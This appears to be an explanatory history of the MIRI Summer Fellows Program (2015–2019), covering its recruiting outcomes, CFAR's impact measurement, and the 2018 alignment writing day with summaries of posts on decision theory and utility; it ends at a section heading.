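# The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2015 to 2019

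## The first program in July 2015 and the researchers it brought to MIRI

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a free residential course of two to three weeks in the San Francisco Bay Area for people who wanted to do mathematical research on AI alignment. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, even when the systems are far more capable than people. Two nonprofits ran the course together every summer from 2015 to 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked on the mathematics of alignment and wanted more people who could do it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which held workshops on reasoning and decision-making, designed and ran the first course for MIRI. In 2017 and 2018 the course was called the AI Summer Fellows Program. Most of the record of it comes from staff of the two organizations, some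 of it from posts that also asked for donations.

### Why MIRI wanted a course in 2015

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, became the institute's executive director in May 2015. He wrote in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* (2015) that growing the research team was one of his top priorities. The team had three members that summer.

By the time the program began, attention to AI risk had grown faster than the number of people working on it. One week into the program, Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that, by his count, fewer than five people in the world had been working on alignment full-time when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published a year earlier. He put the turning point in January 2015, when the newly formed Future of Life Institute brought AI academics, industry research groups and the organizations studying long-term AI risk to a conference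 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Soares had expected to have to argue that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk at all, but found that people quickly agreed they did. An open letter followed, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

MIRI could already afford one more researcher, possibly two, while keeping a year's expenses in reserve, and the summer fundraiser that Soares (2015) opened a little later raised about $632,000. MIRI was shorter of candidates than of money. Soares wrote of a "talent bottleneck", which MIRI tried to ease with six summer workshops that introduced interested researchers to open problems, and with a longer course run with CFAR.

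By the end of 2014, CFAR had workshops that participants liked, but it had not yet shown that its training could equip anyone to work directly on an important problem that was short of skilled people. In its review of 2015, CFAR called training that could do this a "minimum strategic product." It took on the fellows program as a chance to build one, and mostly dropped the goals it had declared for 2015. MIRI covered the running costs and paid CFAR another $85,000 for the time its staff spent developing the curriculum and running the course.

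### What the fellows came to study

MIRI's research agenda at the time was agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making agents. In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, sorts the agenda's open problems into high reliability, error tolerance and value specification. Logical uncertainty is the reliability problem most relevant to what came out of the 2015 program.

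Logical uncertainty is the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not yet proved or computed. For example, someone who has not run a long computation does not know its output, even though the code and the input determine it completely. Most everyday uncertainty comes instead from missing facts about the world. Bourgon gives two constraints that any good method should meet. First, the probabilities should respect known logical relations. The claims "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even if nobody can evaluate either claim. Second, the probabilities should respect observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should come to guess that 8 and 3 appear equally often in its decimal expansion, even without a proof.

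In 2015 MIRI's researchers found one algorithm for each constraint. The two approaches seemed incompatible, so the next step was to find a single algorithm that met both constraints. MIRI announced one in 2016 in the paper *Logical Induction*, as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to conjectures in mathematics and computer science faster than deduction can settle them. The idea can be explained as a market in which each claim is a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. The prices are acceptable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. If the prices of "outputs a 3" and "outputs a 7" added up to more than a dollar for one computation after another, a trader could sell both shares each time, collect more than a dollar and pay out at most one. A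 trader could also profit if prices on the digits of π kept straying from the observed frequencies. So a market that no trader can exploit in this way has to satisfy both constraints in the long run.

The fellows who met in July 2015 were coming to a problem that was still open, and people outside MIRI disagreed about how much it mattered. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that commissioned reviews of MIRI's work from eight academics, concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. It also tentatively thought that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research directions it would consider funding, though some of its advisors thought versions of the approach could be of significant value. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers,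 and gave $500,000 for one year.

### The announcement and the participants

CFAR announced the course on the discussion site LessWrong. It would last three weeks in July and be free to those CFAR invited, with help toward travel for people in exceptional financial need. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists the dates as July 7 to 26. Applicants signed up for an admissions interview. The organizers wanted people with mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They planned to split the group into sections where that helped and otherwise to let people with different backgrounds teach each other.

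Readers complained about the short notice. One objected that most people would already have made their summer plans, and that three weeks away from work or study takes a lot of arranging. A reply from the organizers' side acknowledged that the program was "a last-minute idea". They had considered waiting a year but decided it was better to get started. They also argued that they could hardly have planned it earlier, because AI risk had only just become a respectable subject and mathematicians who would have been hard to interest before were now applying. At first the program was conditional on finding at least 14 good participants. An update later confirmed that it would go ahead, with applications still open.

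Neither organization gave the number of participants in its review of the year. The condition suggests at least 14. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) described the second program, which 14 people attended, as "smaller and more focused" than the first. If "smaller" referred to the number of people and not to the cut from three weeks to two, the 2015 group had more than 14.

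### What CFAR taught

CFAR promised to "boost participants as far as possible in four skills". The organizers reused this sentence for the 2018 edition in *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. The 2018 list of skills included CFAR's applied rationality techniques and clear reasoning about the foundations of AI and "other philosophically tricky problems". For the 2015 course, CFAR needed a good deal of material that it did not yet have. Its staff prepared with two short workshops at their office, including one on using the style of thinking in the *Sequences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, to analyze AI risk.

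The techniques CFAR was developing that year included double crux, a format for two people who disagree. They look together for the underlying question whose answer could change both their minds, instead of trading arguments for their positions. A person can also do this alone with two conflicting views of their own, which CFAR calls internal double crux.

In its review, CFAR linked to what it called a "highly incoherent version" of some of the skills it had tried to teach. This appears to be *How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations*, an undated set of notes on the skills an alignment researcher needs. Much of it concerns temperament, including staying engaged with a problem most people would run from, treating expert opinion as evidence rather than a social barrier, and being willing to work on questions without having credentials in the field.

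Other parts are closer to a procedure. "PressurePointing" is the skill of finding where an idea breaks. According to the notes, it is overwhelmingly important because almost no proposal solves the whole alignment problem for advanced agents. If a person can't think of a weak point in their idea, they try it on a stock example, such as building a machine that maximizes paperclips. Once they find a failure, they state it in general terms and ask how a believer in the original idea would answer. If the criticism holds, they try to repair the idea and check that the new version keeps the original's attractive properties. They also ask whether they have found the flaw that is hardest to fix or only a technicality. The exercise is informative only if some ideas survive it.

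### Who joined MIRI

MIRI's statements about hiring became more precise and more modest over time. At the end of 2015, Soares said that the program had "led directly to multiple MIRI hires". In March 2016, MIRI's staff again mentioned "multiple new hires". In August, MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) said that the 2015 program had led to one full-time and two part-time researchers. These statements are compatible, though a reader of the first two might well have assumed there was more than one full-time hire.

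Bourgon's review of 2015 allows a rough check, since it lists the four full-time research fellows MIRI hired that year. Patrick LaVictoire came in March and Jessica Taylor in August. Andrew Critch followed in September, and the last to join was Scott Garrabrant, in December. LaVictoire had joined and Taylor had accepted her post before the program started. One week into the program, Soares wrote that two researchers had already signed on for late summer, presumably Taylor and Critch. That leaves Garrabrant as the one full-time hire from the program. One of the part-time hires was probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a 2015 fellow who became a paid research associate, but the other is harder to identify.

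Bourgon also shares the credit more widely than Soares did. He writes that the six workshops and the fellows program together led MIRI to make job offers to two "extremely promising attendees", Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later. The joint credit looks right for Garrabrant, who was already working on MIRI's problems when he arrived in July. According to the same review, he proposed a conjecture about proof length and counterfactuals at MIRI's first workshop of 2015, and MIRI had held at least two of its summer workshops before the fellows program began.

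### Three alumni

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of former participants, three of whom had been 2015 fellows (CFAR 2017). CFAR chose the cases to highlight its impact on existential risk, so they don't show how the typical fellow fared. They are still useful because CFAR asked people to guess what would have happened without CFAR, and comparing that guess with what did happen gives an estimate of the training's effect.

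The most important case is Garrabrant, a mathematics graduate student at UCLA with a year to go, who was choosing between a postdoc in combinatorics and MIRI. After the program he settled on MIRI and finished his PhD in five months. He said people at the course had got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time of year. He also said that since the program he had reflected more on his research process and had used internal double crux to find a new way of looking at a research question. Asked what he would have done without the program, he guessed that he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc.

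Two remarks in the same case studies make the half year look more significant, though both come from Soares, the director of the institute that hired Garrabrant. Soares considered logical induction MIRI's most important research result of the previous five years, and Garrabrant was primarily responsible for it. Soares also thought MIRI was so short of talent between 2013 and 2016 that if a researcher had not joined, most likely nobody else would have filled the gap. On that view, the program brought the work on logical induction forward by some months, and there is a smaller chance that Garrabrant would not have joined without it.

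Benson-Tilsen was a graduate student in logic at UC Berkeley who was already interested in AI safety but had assumed he would need several more years of education and qualifications before he could contribute. At the program he realized that he did not need to wait for permission, which is very close to the goal described in the notes on skills. He later assisted with Garrabrant's research and helped prepare MIRI papers. He credited CFAR with improving his ability to do research, particularly to keep the big picture in view.

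Eric Bruylant had read a lot about AI safety and came to the program with ambitious ideas. He said he left with the skills and social network to act on some of them. He described the mindset of the people at CFAR as "the exact opposite of learned helplessness". While in the Bay Area for the program, he heard about Arbital, a startup building an online platform for discussing complex topics. In early 2016 he got back in touch about joining and became its community architect. He guessed that the changes in him probably would not have happened without CFAR.

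### Was it a "resounding success"?

CFAR's review quoted Soares calling the program "a resounding success" in which many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research. One participant disagreed in the comments on LessWrong, writing that they did not feel they had gained new skills and that it was not at all clear to them that anyone had. They said people had learned about new ideas, used skills they already had, become convinced of various positions and made social connections, which was more than enough to explain the hires. They called the program an interesting experiment whose results were hard to evaluate.

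Soares conceded in reply that he was not claiming the program had developed skill in every participant, or even in the median one. But he maintained that it had had drastic positive effects on a few people and had led directly to hires, at least one of which would not have happened otherwise. Asked in the thread under CFAR's review whether he was judging the program only by its top tier, he answered, "Yes, precisely". He had expected such a course to nudge a few people slightly toward alignment research someday, so he considered turning one very talented person into an alignment researcher in three weeks a resounding success. He would have been astonished if half the group had followed.

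Another commenter found this a peculiar definition of success and asked whether CFAR would advertise by telling a room of participants that only one of them would see a strong positive effect. A defender of the program answered that CFAR would not do so for a paid workshop, but this one was free and experimental. The defender, judging as a mathematician, said it had produced two "top-notch" researchers for MIRI, "excluding myself", and several more whom the defender would vote to hire if MIRI had the money and staff. The wording suggests that the defender was part of MIRI or very close to it.

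The participant was asking whether the course taught skills, while Soares was mostly answering a question about recruitment. The participant has the stronger argument about skills. Garrabrant's account of why he chose MIRI so quickly is mainly about the people around him, as the participant had suggested. The evidence for improved skills consists of what selected alumni later said about themselves. CFAR had devised a measure of participants' usefulness before and after training that year, but found it too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly.

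Soares's case for recruitment is stronger, but it depends on one or two people. If the hire who "would not have happened otherwise" was Garrabrant, Soares was more confident about it than Garrabrant was a year later. Soares may instead have meant Bárász or one of the part-time researchers.

In the thread, a defender offered $100,000 as a benchmark, arguing that anything that spent less than that and caused a small number of top-caliber researchers to work full-time on AI safety would be extremely effective. This was not the program's cost, and neither organization published a total. CFAR's fee alone was $85,000, which would leave $15,000 under the benchmark for all other running costs, or a little over $1,000 per person for 14 people over three weeks. The total was probably higher than $100,000, although part of the fee paid for a curriculum that CFAR could use again. CFAR's staff wrote that,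 despite Soares's verdict, they felt they had left "a lot of opportunity on the table" and meant to pick it up in a second program the following summer.

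## The shorter 2016 program, the 2017 change of name and CFAR's measure of impact

CFAR ran the course a second time in June 2016. This time MIRI announced it, together with a colloquium series it was hosting with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from May 27 to June 17. The colloquium brought in established AI scientists, such as Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, to talk about making AI systems robust and reliable. The fellows program was for newcomers who might contribute to MIRI's own research. It would start two days after the colloquium ended and double as a "high-intensity research retreat" where MIRI's staff and possible collaborators could get to know each other. The course, rooms and meals were free.

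### The 2016 schedule

The 14 fellows ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors, according to MIRI's recap. MIRI announced that the program would end on July 3, while CFAR's call for applications gave July 4. The recap gives the program's length as 16 days, which fits CFAR's date if one counts both June 19 and July 4. The 2015 program had lasted 20 days by the same count, so the 2016 program was only four days shorter, although the two were described as "three weeks" and "two weeks" long.

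The program opened with a four-day CFAR retreat and a day of rest. A two-day course on MIRI's research agenda followed, then three days of group work on research topics, similar to a MIRI workshop. After another day off, fellows spent the last three days practicing forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how people can make numerical predictions and score them afterwards, and meeting MIRI researchers one-on-one. During those days they also discussed "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system can fail and looking for how, and planned future research and collaborations.

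That makes 12 working days and two days off. The other two of the 16 days were presumably for arrival and departure. Joint research took three working days and CFAR's retreat took four. Including the two-day course on the agenda, the fellows spent five days mainly on MIRI's research problems. By then MIRI was dividing its research between agent foundations and a new agenda on systems that resemble present-day machine learning, and it did not say how the course divided its time between them.

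MIRI reported no results from the three days, which is very little time for original mathematics. In the same recap, it listed many outputs of the colloquium, including new formalisms for reasoning about logical counterfactuals and software environments for testing AI safety problems. It also reported that the colloquium's attendees would have liked more structure, but it gave no feedback on the fellows program. MIRI described the program's main purpose as building problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, so it may not have expected results, but it did not report whether the fellows' skills had improved.

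In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) announced that one participant, Abram Demski, had accepted a position as a research fellow. Demski was finishing a PhD in computer science at the University of Southern California and had attended both the colloquium and the fellows program. He had also been a MIRI research associate for the past year, and MIRI credited him with significant contributions to its research. He might well have received the same offer without attending either event, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. MIRI (2017) reported in its newsletter that by July 2017, Demski and the 2015 fellow Tsvi Benson-Tilsen were two of its four new full-time researchers.

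### A new name in 2017

In 2017 the program became the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) and moved to September. Neither organization seems to have explained the new name, but the reason may be that MIRI had not asked for the program that year. A senior member of CFAR's staff wrote in the *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* that CFAR had run the 2015 and 2016 programs at MIRI's request, but that in 2017 MIRI "didn't need us to run the program for them". CFAR ran it anyway because it wanted to get better at helping people tackle AI risk, and because its staff kept finding promising lines of inquiry when they worked with mathematicians and programmers.

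MIRI's plans for 2017 help explain its lower interest. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute had a smaller events budget and was holding more internal research retreats. Its senior staff had come to think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. They planned to put more effort into exploratory research that would stay private at least until late 2017. MIRI was also looking for software engineers. Given these plans, a course that introduced mathematicians to MIRI's published problems would have been less useful than it had been two years earlier.

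MIRI still took part, and wrote in its October newsletter that it "helped run" the program with CFAR (MIRI, 2017). It reported nothing else about the program that fall and had done little to advertise it. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed job openings at other institutes and a fellowship at UCLA but included no call for AISFP applications, and neither did the July newsletter. CFAR did the recruiting, and its mid-July alumni newsletter listed AISFP among its upcoming workshops, with a link for applications (CFAR, 2017).

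The 2017 edition is the most poorly documented of the five. According to the retrospective, AISFP occupied CFAR for "pretty much the whole month of September". That probably includes preparation, so the course itself may have been shorter. Timelines Wiki gives exact dates for the 2015 program but has no entry for this one. No schedule, list of participants or participant's account seems to be public.

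The only figures for the 2017 program come from MIRI's update on its 2018 recruiting, which reported 50 applications for 20 places (MIRI, 2018). If all the places were filled, the group was about 40% larger than in 2016, and the organizers accepted two in five applicants. MIRI also called the 2018 program "more mathematically flavored than in 2017". This is the main hint about what the 2017 fellows studied, and it fits CFAR's remark about working with programmers as well as mathematicians.

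The organizers later treated the 2017 course as part of the same series. When the old name returned in 2019, the call for applications, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, described that year's program as the "fifth annual" one, which is correct only if 2017 and 2018 are counted.

### How CFAR counted its impact

According to the retrospective, it was too early to judge AISFP because results were "still incoming". But CFAR had spent much of the year trying to measure the effect of its programs as a whole. CFAR (2017) told its alumni that Dan Keys, its research analyst, led the work. Timelines Wiki dates the resulting report to December 16, 2017, the same day as CFAR's appeal for donations.

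CFAR was trying to measure a counterfactual effect, the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without CFAR. In May 2016, and again in June 2017 with an updated version, it sent all its alumni a survey. The survey asked whether they thought their positive impact on the world had increased because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. CFAR then coded each person's answers by hand. As CFAR explains in the report, a person had an "increase in expected impact" if they met three criteria:

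- Their current path was high-impact.
- It was substantially better than their old path.
- CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

The criteria were clearest for donors, who had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income. They also had to have given at least $5,000 more than on their old path, and $5,000 more than they would have been expected to give without CFAR. Research careers had no equally clear threshold. A path could count as high-impact because of what CFAR expected from it, provided the person was taking concrete steps.

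Of the 894 alumni CFAR had in June 2017, 159 (about 18%) met all three criteria. Fifteen of them had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it. Another 28 had taken concrete steps toward a career in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job in the field or a record of relevant work. The 159 also included 32 donors and 17 people who had led or helped with local groups and events.

A $5,000 donor and the founder of a research institute count equally in a tally like this, so CFAR also rated the size of each increase from 0.1 to 10. CFAR found these ratings less helpful than it had hoped, because it thought people's impacts differed by a factor of more than 100, the scale's whole range, and it could not tell whether someone at the top deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200. This matters for the fellows program because Soares's defense of the 2015 edition depended on its effect on one or two exceptional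 people, which a scale that stops at 10 could badly understate.

CFAR used these ratings to compare its special AI-focused programs with its ordinary workshops. When a person had attended several programs, CFAR could not easily tell which one had caused their increase, so it did the calculation twice. One version gave every program the person had attended full credit for their rating, and the other gave credit only to the first program they had attended. For example, if someone rated 6 had gone to an ordinary workshop and later to the fellows program, both programs would get a 6 in the full-credit version, but only the workshop would get it in the other.

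With full credit, the average increase in impact per participant was 3.7 times as large for AI-focused programs as for ordinary workshops. With first-program credit, the ratio was 2.9. CFAR averaged the two and reported "roughly 3.3 times as much". The true ratio could lie outside the range between the two results. Full credit counts a person four times if they attended four programs, and people who keep coming back are probably unusually committed. First-program credit leaves out any fellow who had already been to a workshop. Both methods use the same ratings, so they share any errors in them.

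### What the 3.3 can tell us about the fellows program

The AI-focused programs in this comparison were the fellows program and two quite different ones. The Workshop on AI Safety Strategy was about a week of forecasting and strategy for people curious about the field. In 2016, CFAR for Machine Learning Researchers consisted of a four-day rationality workshop and a day of discussion about the long-term effects of AI. CFAR wrote that it had struggled to assess how well the machine learning program achieved its aim. It did not publish a separate figure for the fellows program, which could have done much better than 3.3 or somewhat worse.

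The 2017 fellows program could not have contributed to the figure, although CFAR's report mentions that it was called AISFP. CFAR counted alumni as of June 2017, and by mid-July it already had answers from about 450 people, while AISFP was still taking applications. Anyone from the 2017 group who appears in the data is there because of an earlier CFAR program. The fellows program's share of the evidence therefore comes only from the 2015 and 2016 programs. The 2016 fellows had finished less than a year before the second survey went out.

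A bigger problem is selection. The organizers chose fellows for their mathematical ability and their interest in alignment, and people like that were already more likely to end up in alignment research, whatever CFAR did. CFAR had noted some alumni as involved in the rationality community or in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) before they came to CFAR. Of these, 32% had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the rest. If the AI-focused programs had admitted only people from the first group and the ordinary workshops only people from the second, the AI-focused programs would have produced 2.3 times as many such increases per participant, even if they were no better at changing anyone's path. The real difference in admissions was surely smaller, and this ratio ignores the size of each increase. But the ratio reflects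 only one trait, and the fellows program's selection for mathematical ability could have added to the difference.

CFAR acknowledged that things that predict an increase do not necessarily cause it. The criteria were also meant to exclude people who would have done equally well anyway, which is hard to judge in a case like Demski's. His path was clearly high-impact by CFAR's standards, but he had been on it for a year before the 2016 program. Someone coding his answers would have had to guess whether two weeks in June had made it substantially better.

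These guesses came from people with an interest in the answer. Alumni judged their own lives, and CFAR's staff judged whether CFAR deserved credit. AI-focused programs were free and depended on donations, so the finding that they did best helped CFAR's case to donors. One commenter on the retrospective objected that CFAR had not listed the unreliability of self-reports among its report's limitations, and suspected that CFAR trusted the numbers too much.

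The interviews that followed the survey partly answer this. In July 2017, CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews and wrote profiles of 22 of them. Two did not respond or did not want a profile, and CFAR dropped the other five because it seemed not to have affected their paths much. CFAR had picked all 29 partly because it seemed plausible that it had influenced them, but a short conversation changed that impression for almost a fifth of the people it spoke to.

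CFAR also worded its questions sensibly. Interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. They reasoned that polite people tend to agree when asked whether CFAR helped, but when asked about their counterfactual self, they will want to say that this self is doing well too. For people who worked at organizations, CFAR's staff also asked themselves how replaceable the person was and how large a donation the employer would accept in exchange for losing them.

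The profiles are the report's best evidence for the special programs. Nine of the 22 people did technical work on AI safety. For four of those nine, an AI-focused program had been the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR, although only about one in nine of CFAR's programs had that focus. All four were also among the 13 people whose increase in impact CFAR considered at least as valuable as a new hire at an effective altruism organization. However, the people profiled were strongly selected. All 12 who were doing direct work on AI safety, technical or not, had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. CFAR had recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. It kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, so outsiders cannot check its judgments.

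Missing answers could also have skewed the results in either direction. Roughly half of the alumni did not fill out the survey, and about a quarter of those who did were counted as having no increase because they had written too little for CFAR to tell. The total of 159 could therefore be too low. The ratio of 3.3 could be too high if former fellows were more likely to answer than people who had been to an ordinary workshop, and CFAR did not publish response rates by program. CFAR also pointed out that profiles of its most successful alumni would miss any harm, such as someone who would have done important work but turned to something less useful because of CFAR.

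The report makes it plausible that AI-focused programs did more per participant than ordinary workshops, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from what happened at the programs and how much from who attended.

### How alignment programs measure their effect in 2026

Evaluation has not become much more rigorous since then, although the field now has many more programs and far more money. Of 17 well-known AI safety training programs in 2026, none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those that estimate a counterfactual effect still do it by asking participants. MATS, one of the largest, surveyed its alumni, and 46% responded, about the same share as for CFAR in 2017. MATS reported that 78% of respondents thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, which combines a weak claim with a fairly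 strong one. AI Safety Camp, a much cheaper program, went further by paying for an outside assessment of whether participants later published research. The assessors still had to judge which participants would have done so anyway.

An obvious way to improve on this is to follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place. They resemble the weakest people admitted in ability and motivation, so a difference between the two groups' later careers would be some evidence of the program's effect. A lottery among the best applicants would give better evidence, but people who run these programs object that they would lose some of their strongest fellows when they may have only a few years left to make a difference. Following rejected applicants avoids this problem. The 2017 fellows program must have turned away about 30 people, too few for a firm estimate from one year, and neither CFAR nor MIRI seems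 to have reported what those people did next.

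## The 2018 program and its first public writing day

MIRI advertised the 2018 program three months ahead, in its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018). The free course ran in the San Francisco Bay Area for 18 days, from June 27 to July 14, two days longer than the 2016 program. Applications were due by April 20, and CFAR and MIRI also posted calls for them on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They planned for 20 to 24 participants and wanted to teach four skills: CFAR's rationality techniques, clear reasoning about the foundations of AI, forecasting both how AI will develop and what attempts to align it could achieve, and doing technical alignment research while paying attention to one's own habits of thought. For the last of these, the organizers promised crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory (how an agent should choose between actions) and reflection (how an agent can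 reason about itself and agents like it).

A reader of *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* would have liked to attend but pointed out that the dates clashed with ICML, IJCAI and AAMAS, three major AI conferences. The organizers replied that academic schedules and staff availability had left them little choice, and promised to take the conference calendar into account the next year. The clash probably kept some people who already worked in machine learning from applying.

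### More than 170 applications

In September, MIRI reported over 170 applications for 30 places. If the organizers filled every place, they accepted at most 18% of applicants, compared with 40% in 2017. Applications had more than tripled since 2017, while places had grown by half.

The organizers also took a while to choose among applicants. According to comments under the LessWrong announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, they were still accepting applications on April 25, five days after the deadline. One applicant, who was in a chat group with many others, wrote that as far as they could tell, nobody there had received an answer. A member of MIRI's team had told this applicant that having several decision-makers was slowing the process. The organizers marked applications as closed on June 8, less than three weeks before the program started.

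CFAR instructors and MIRI researchers taught the course, and MIRI's six summer interns also attended. The 30 places may have been 24 for outside applicants, the maximum the organizers had announced, plus six for the interns. MIRI did not say whether the 30 included the interns. If it did, and the interns had not applied separately, the acceptance rate for everyone else was at most 14%.

MIRI found the 2018 program more mathematical than the 2017 one. It also wrote that the program seemed more successful than in previous years at digging into alignment problems and at starting collaborations, both among participants and with MIRI's staff. MIRI published no measure to support these comparisons, such as a participant survey or a count of joint projects.

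MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported on eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers that the institute had run that year as part of a push to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019. One participant had joined MIRI full-time, four had taken internships and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI gave no such figures for the fellows program. The workshops may also explain why that program became more mathematical, since MIRI now had another way to meet engineers.

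### The writing day

On July 10, the fourteenth day of the program, the organizers gave everyone the whole day to write up their ideas and post them on the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team had just opened in a closed beta. The forum was meant to replace an older site, agentfoundations.org, which was hard for new researchers to get started on and covered only one approach to alignment. Only invited members could post or comment on the new forum, but their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. The forum officially launched on October 29. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that one of its core goals was to make it easier for new people to start doing technical alignment research.

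The number of posts led one reader to ask, in a comment on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, whether this was the forum's normal volume. Someone who had visited the program to talk with the fellows about blogging replied that it was a "one-off thing", though there might be more such days. The goal was for participants to learn that they could "just sit down and turn an idea into a blogpost". One participant suspected that the organizers had not expected so many people to finish. A reply confirmed this and added that the year before, "we got approximately two." The program therefore seems to have tried something similar in 2017.

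Two readers complained that so many posts at once were hard to digest, and that the posts would have received more discussion if they had come out over several days. The organizers had wanted participants to read and comment on each other's work after finishing their own, but this happened less than they had hoped. By the following summer, when the program held a second writing day, LessWrong was getting about five or six posts a day on average, according to *Announcement*.

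*AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects 28 posts from 24 accounts. The collection does not exactly match one day's work, because it includes *An Agent is a Worldline in Tegmark V*, which went up on the evening of July 11, and omits *Non-resolve as Resolve*, which Linda Linsefors posted on the afternoon of the writing day.

Judging mostly by their titles, the posts fall into these groups:

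| Subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and counterfactuals | 8 | *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory*; *An environment for studying counterfactuals* |
| What agents, goals and utility functions are | 7 | *A universal score for optimizers*; *Conceptual problems with utility functions* |
| How learning systems go wrong or can be checked | 7 | *Bounding Goodhart's Law*; *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* |
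| Probability and betting | 4 | *Probability is fake, frequency is real*; *Generalized Kelly betting* |
| Other | 2 | *Mathematical Mindset*; *Dependent Type Theory and Zero-Shot Reasoning* |

About two thirds of them are close to MIRI's agent foundations agenda, which fits the crash courses and MIRI's description of the program as mathematical.

### Same code, different goals

Some of the posts were very short. Joar Skalse's *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (2018) is three paragraphs long. Skalse defined a utility function as a function that assigns a number to each possible state of the world. An agent optimizes the function if it pushes the world toward states with higher numbers. If two copies of an agent that wants to "gain resources" are in the same environment, each tries to get the resources for itself, so they push the world toward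 different states. By this definition, they are optimizing different utility functions, although their code is identical.

Robert Miles explained in the comments that the difference arises because the code in effect contains the word "me". The goal "maximize the resources that I control" doesn't assign a number to any state of the world until we know which agent "I" refers to.

Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that very smart agents would avoid the conflict. Before making any observations, such an agent would not know which copy it was, so it would rewrite itself to pursue a weighted sum of all the copies' interests. Skalse answered that any two agents have a reason to cooperate if they would lose less by enforcing a deal than by fighting, so the argument was not specific to copies. Cousin_it replied that copies barely need a deal, since they reason identically until they observe different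 things. Chris van Merwijk added that an agent might not know it had copies, or might be unable to change its own code before making some observations.

This exchange doesn't refute Skalse's claim, since cousin_it was talking about idealized agents that can rewrite themselves. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, asked a harder question, "Why should I care about this result?" Nobody answered him in the thread. One possible answer is that a developer who runs many copies of an AI system can't assume the copies will work toward the same end just because they run the same code.

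### Why use probabilities at all?

Abram Demski's far longer post, *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), is about why a rational agent should act on probabilities. A well-known argument is that someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski thought this argument was useful in practice but unsatisfying, because it justifies real decisions by what would happen in imaginary betting games. He preferred an argument from the complete class theorems, which start from the decisions.

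His example has two possible worlds, and the agent does not know which one it is in. Action A is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, action B is worth 2 in both, and action C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between A and C can expect 5.5 in either world. This is better than choosing B, although B may look like a reasonable cautious choice because neither A nor C alone beats it in both worlds. A choice is "admissible" if no alternative, including mixtures like this one, is at least as good in every world and better in at least one, so B is not admissible.

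According to the theorem, every admissible choice is the best one for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. A graph shows why, with each option's value in the first world on one axis and its value in the second on the other. Because the agent can mix any two options, the achievable points form a region without dents. An admissible choice lies on the region's upper edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. In the example, the edge runs straight from A to C, which corresponds to a 50% probability for each world. No probabilities make B the best choice, because A or C always has an expected value of at least 5.5.

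So an agent that never turns down an improvement with no downside behaves as if it assigned probabilities. Using coin flips in the argument assumes some probability from the start, but Demski sketched a way to avoid this by treating the coins as part of the world.

He then applied the same argument to people instead of worlds. If no change to a group's decision would make one member better off without making another worse off, the decision maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. This result is close to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that Demski considered the best justification for utilitarianism. But the weights don't have to be equal, so the result is not an argument for treating everyone the same.

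Jessica Taylor, whom MIRI had hired in 2015, found a mistake in the main theorem. Demski had claimed that the probabilities would all be above zero. Taylor's counterexample was a forecaster who loses points according to the square of the error and always gives heads a 0% chance. No other forecast does better if the coin lands tails, so this one is admissible, but only someone who ruled out heads would choose it. Demski agreed and corrected the post. He also largely accepted her second criticism, that the theorem lets one describe a good choice, after the fact, as maximizing expected value but does not show that the agent reached it that way. This limits what one can conclude from the theorem about how an agent should reason. MIRI's interns still built on the approach over the summer.

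### How much of it came from the fellows

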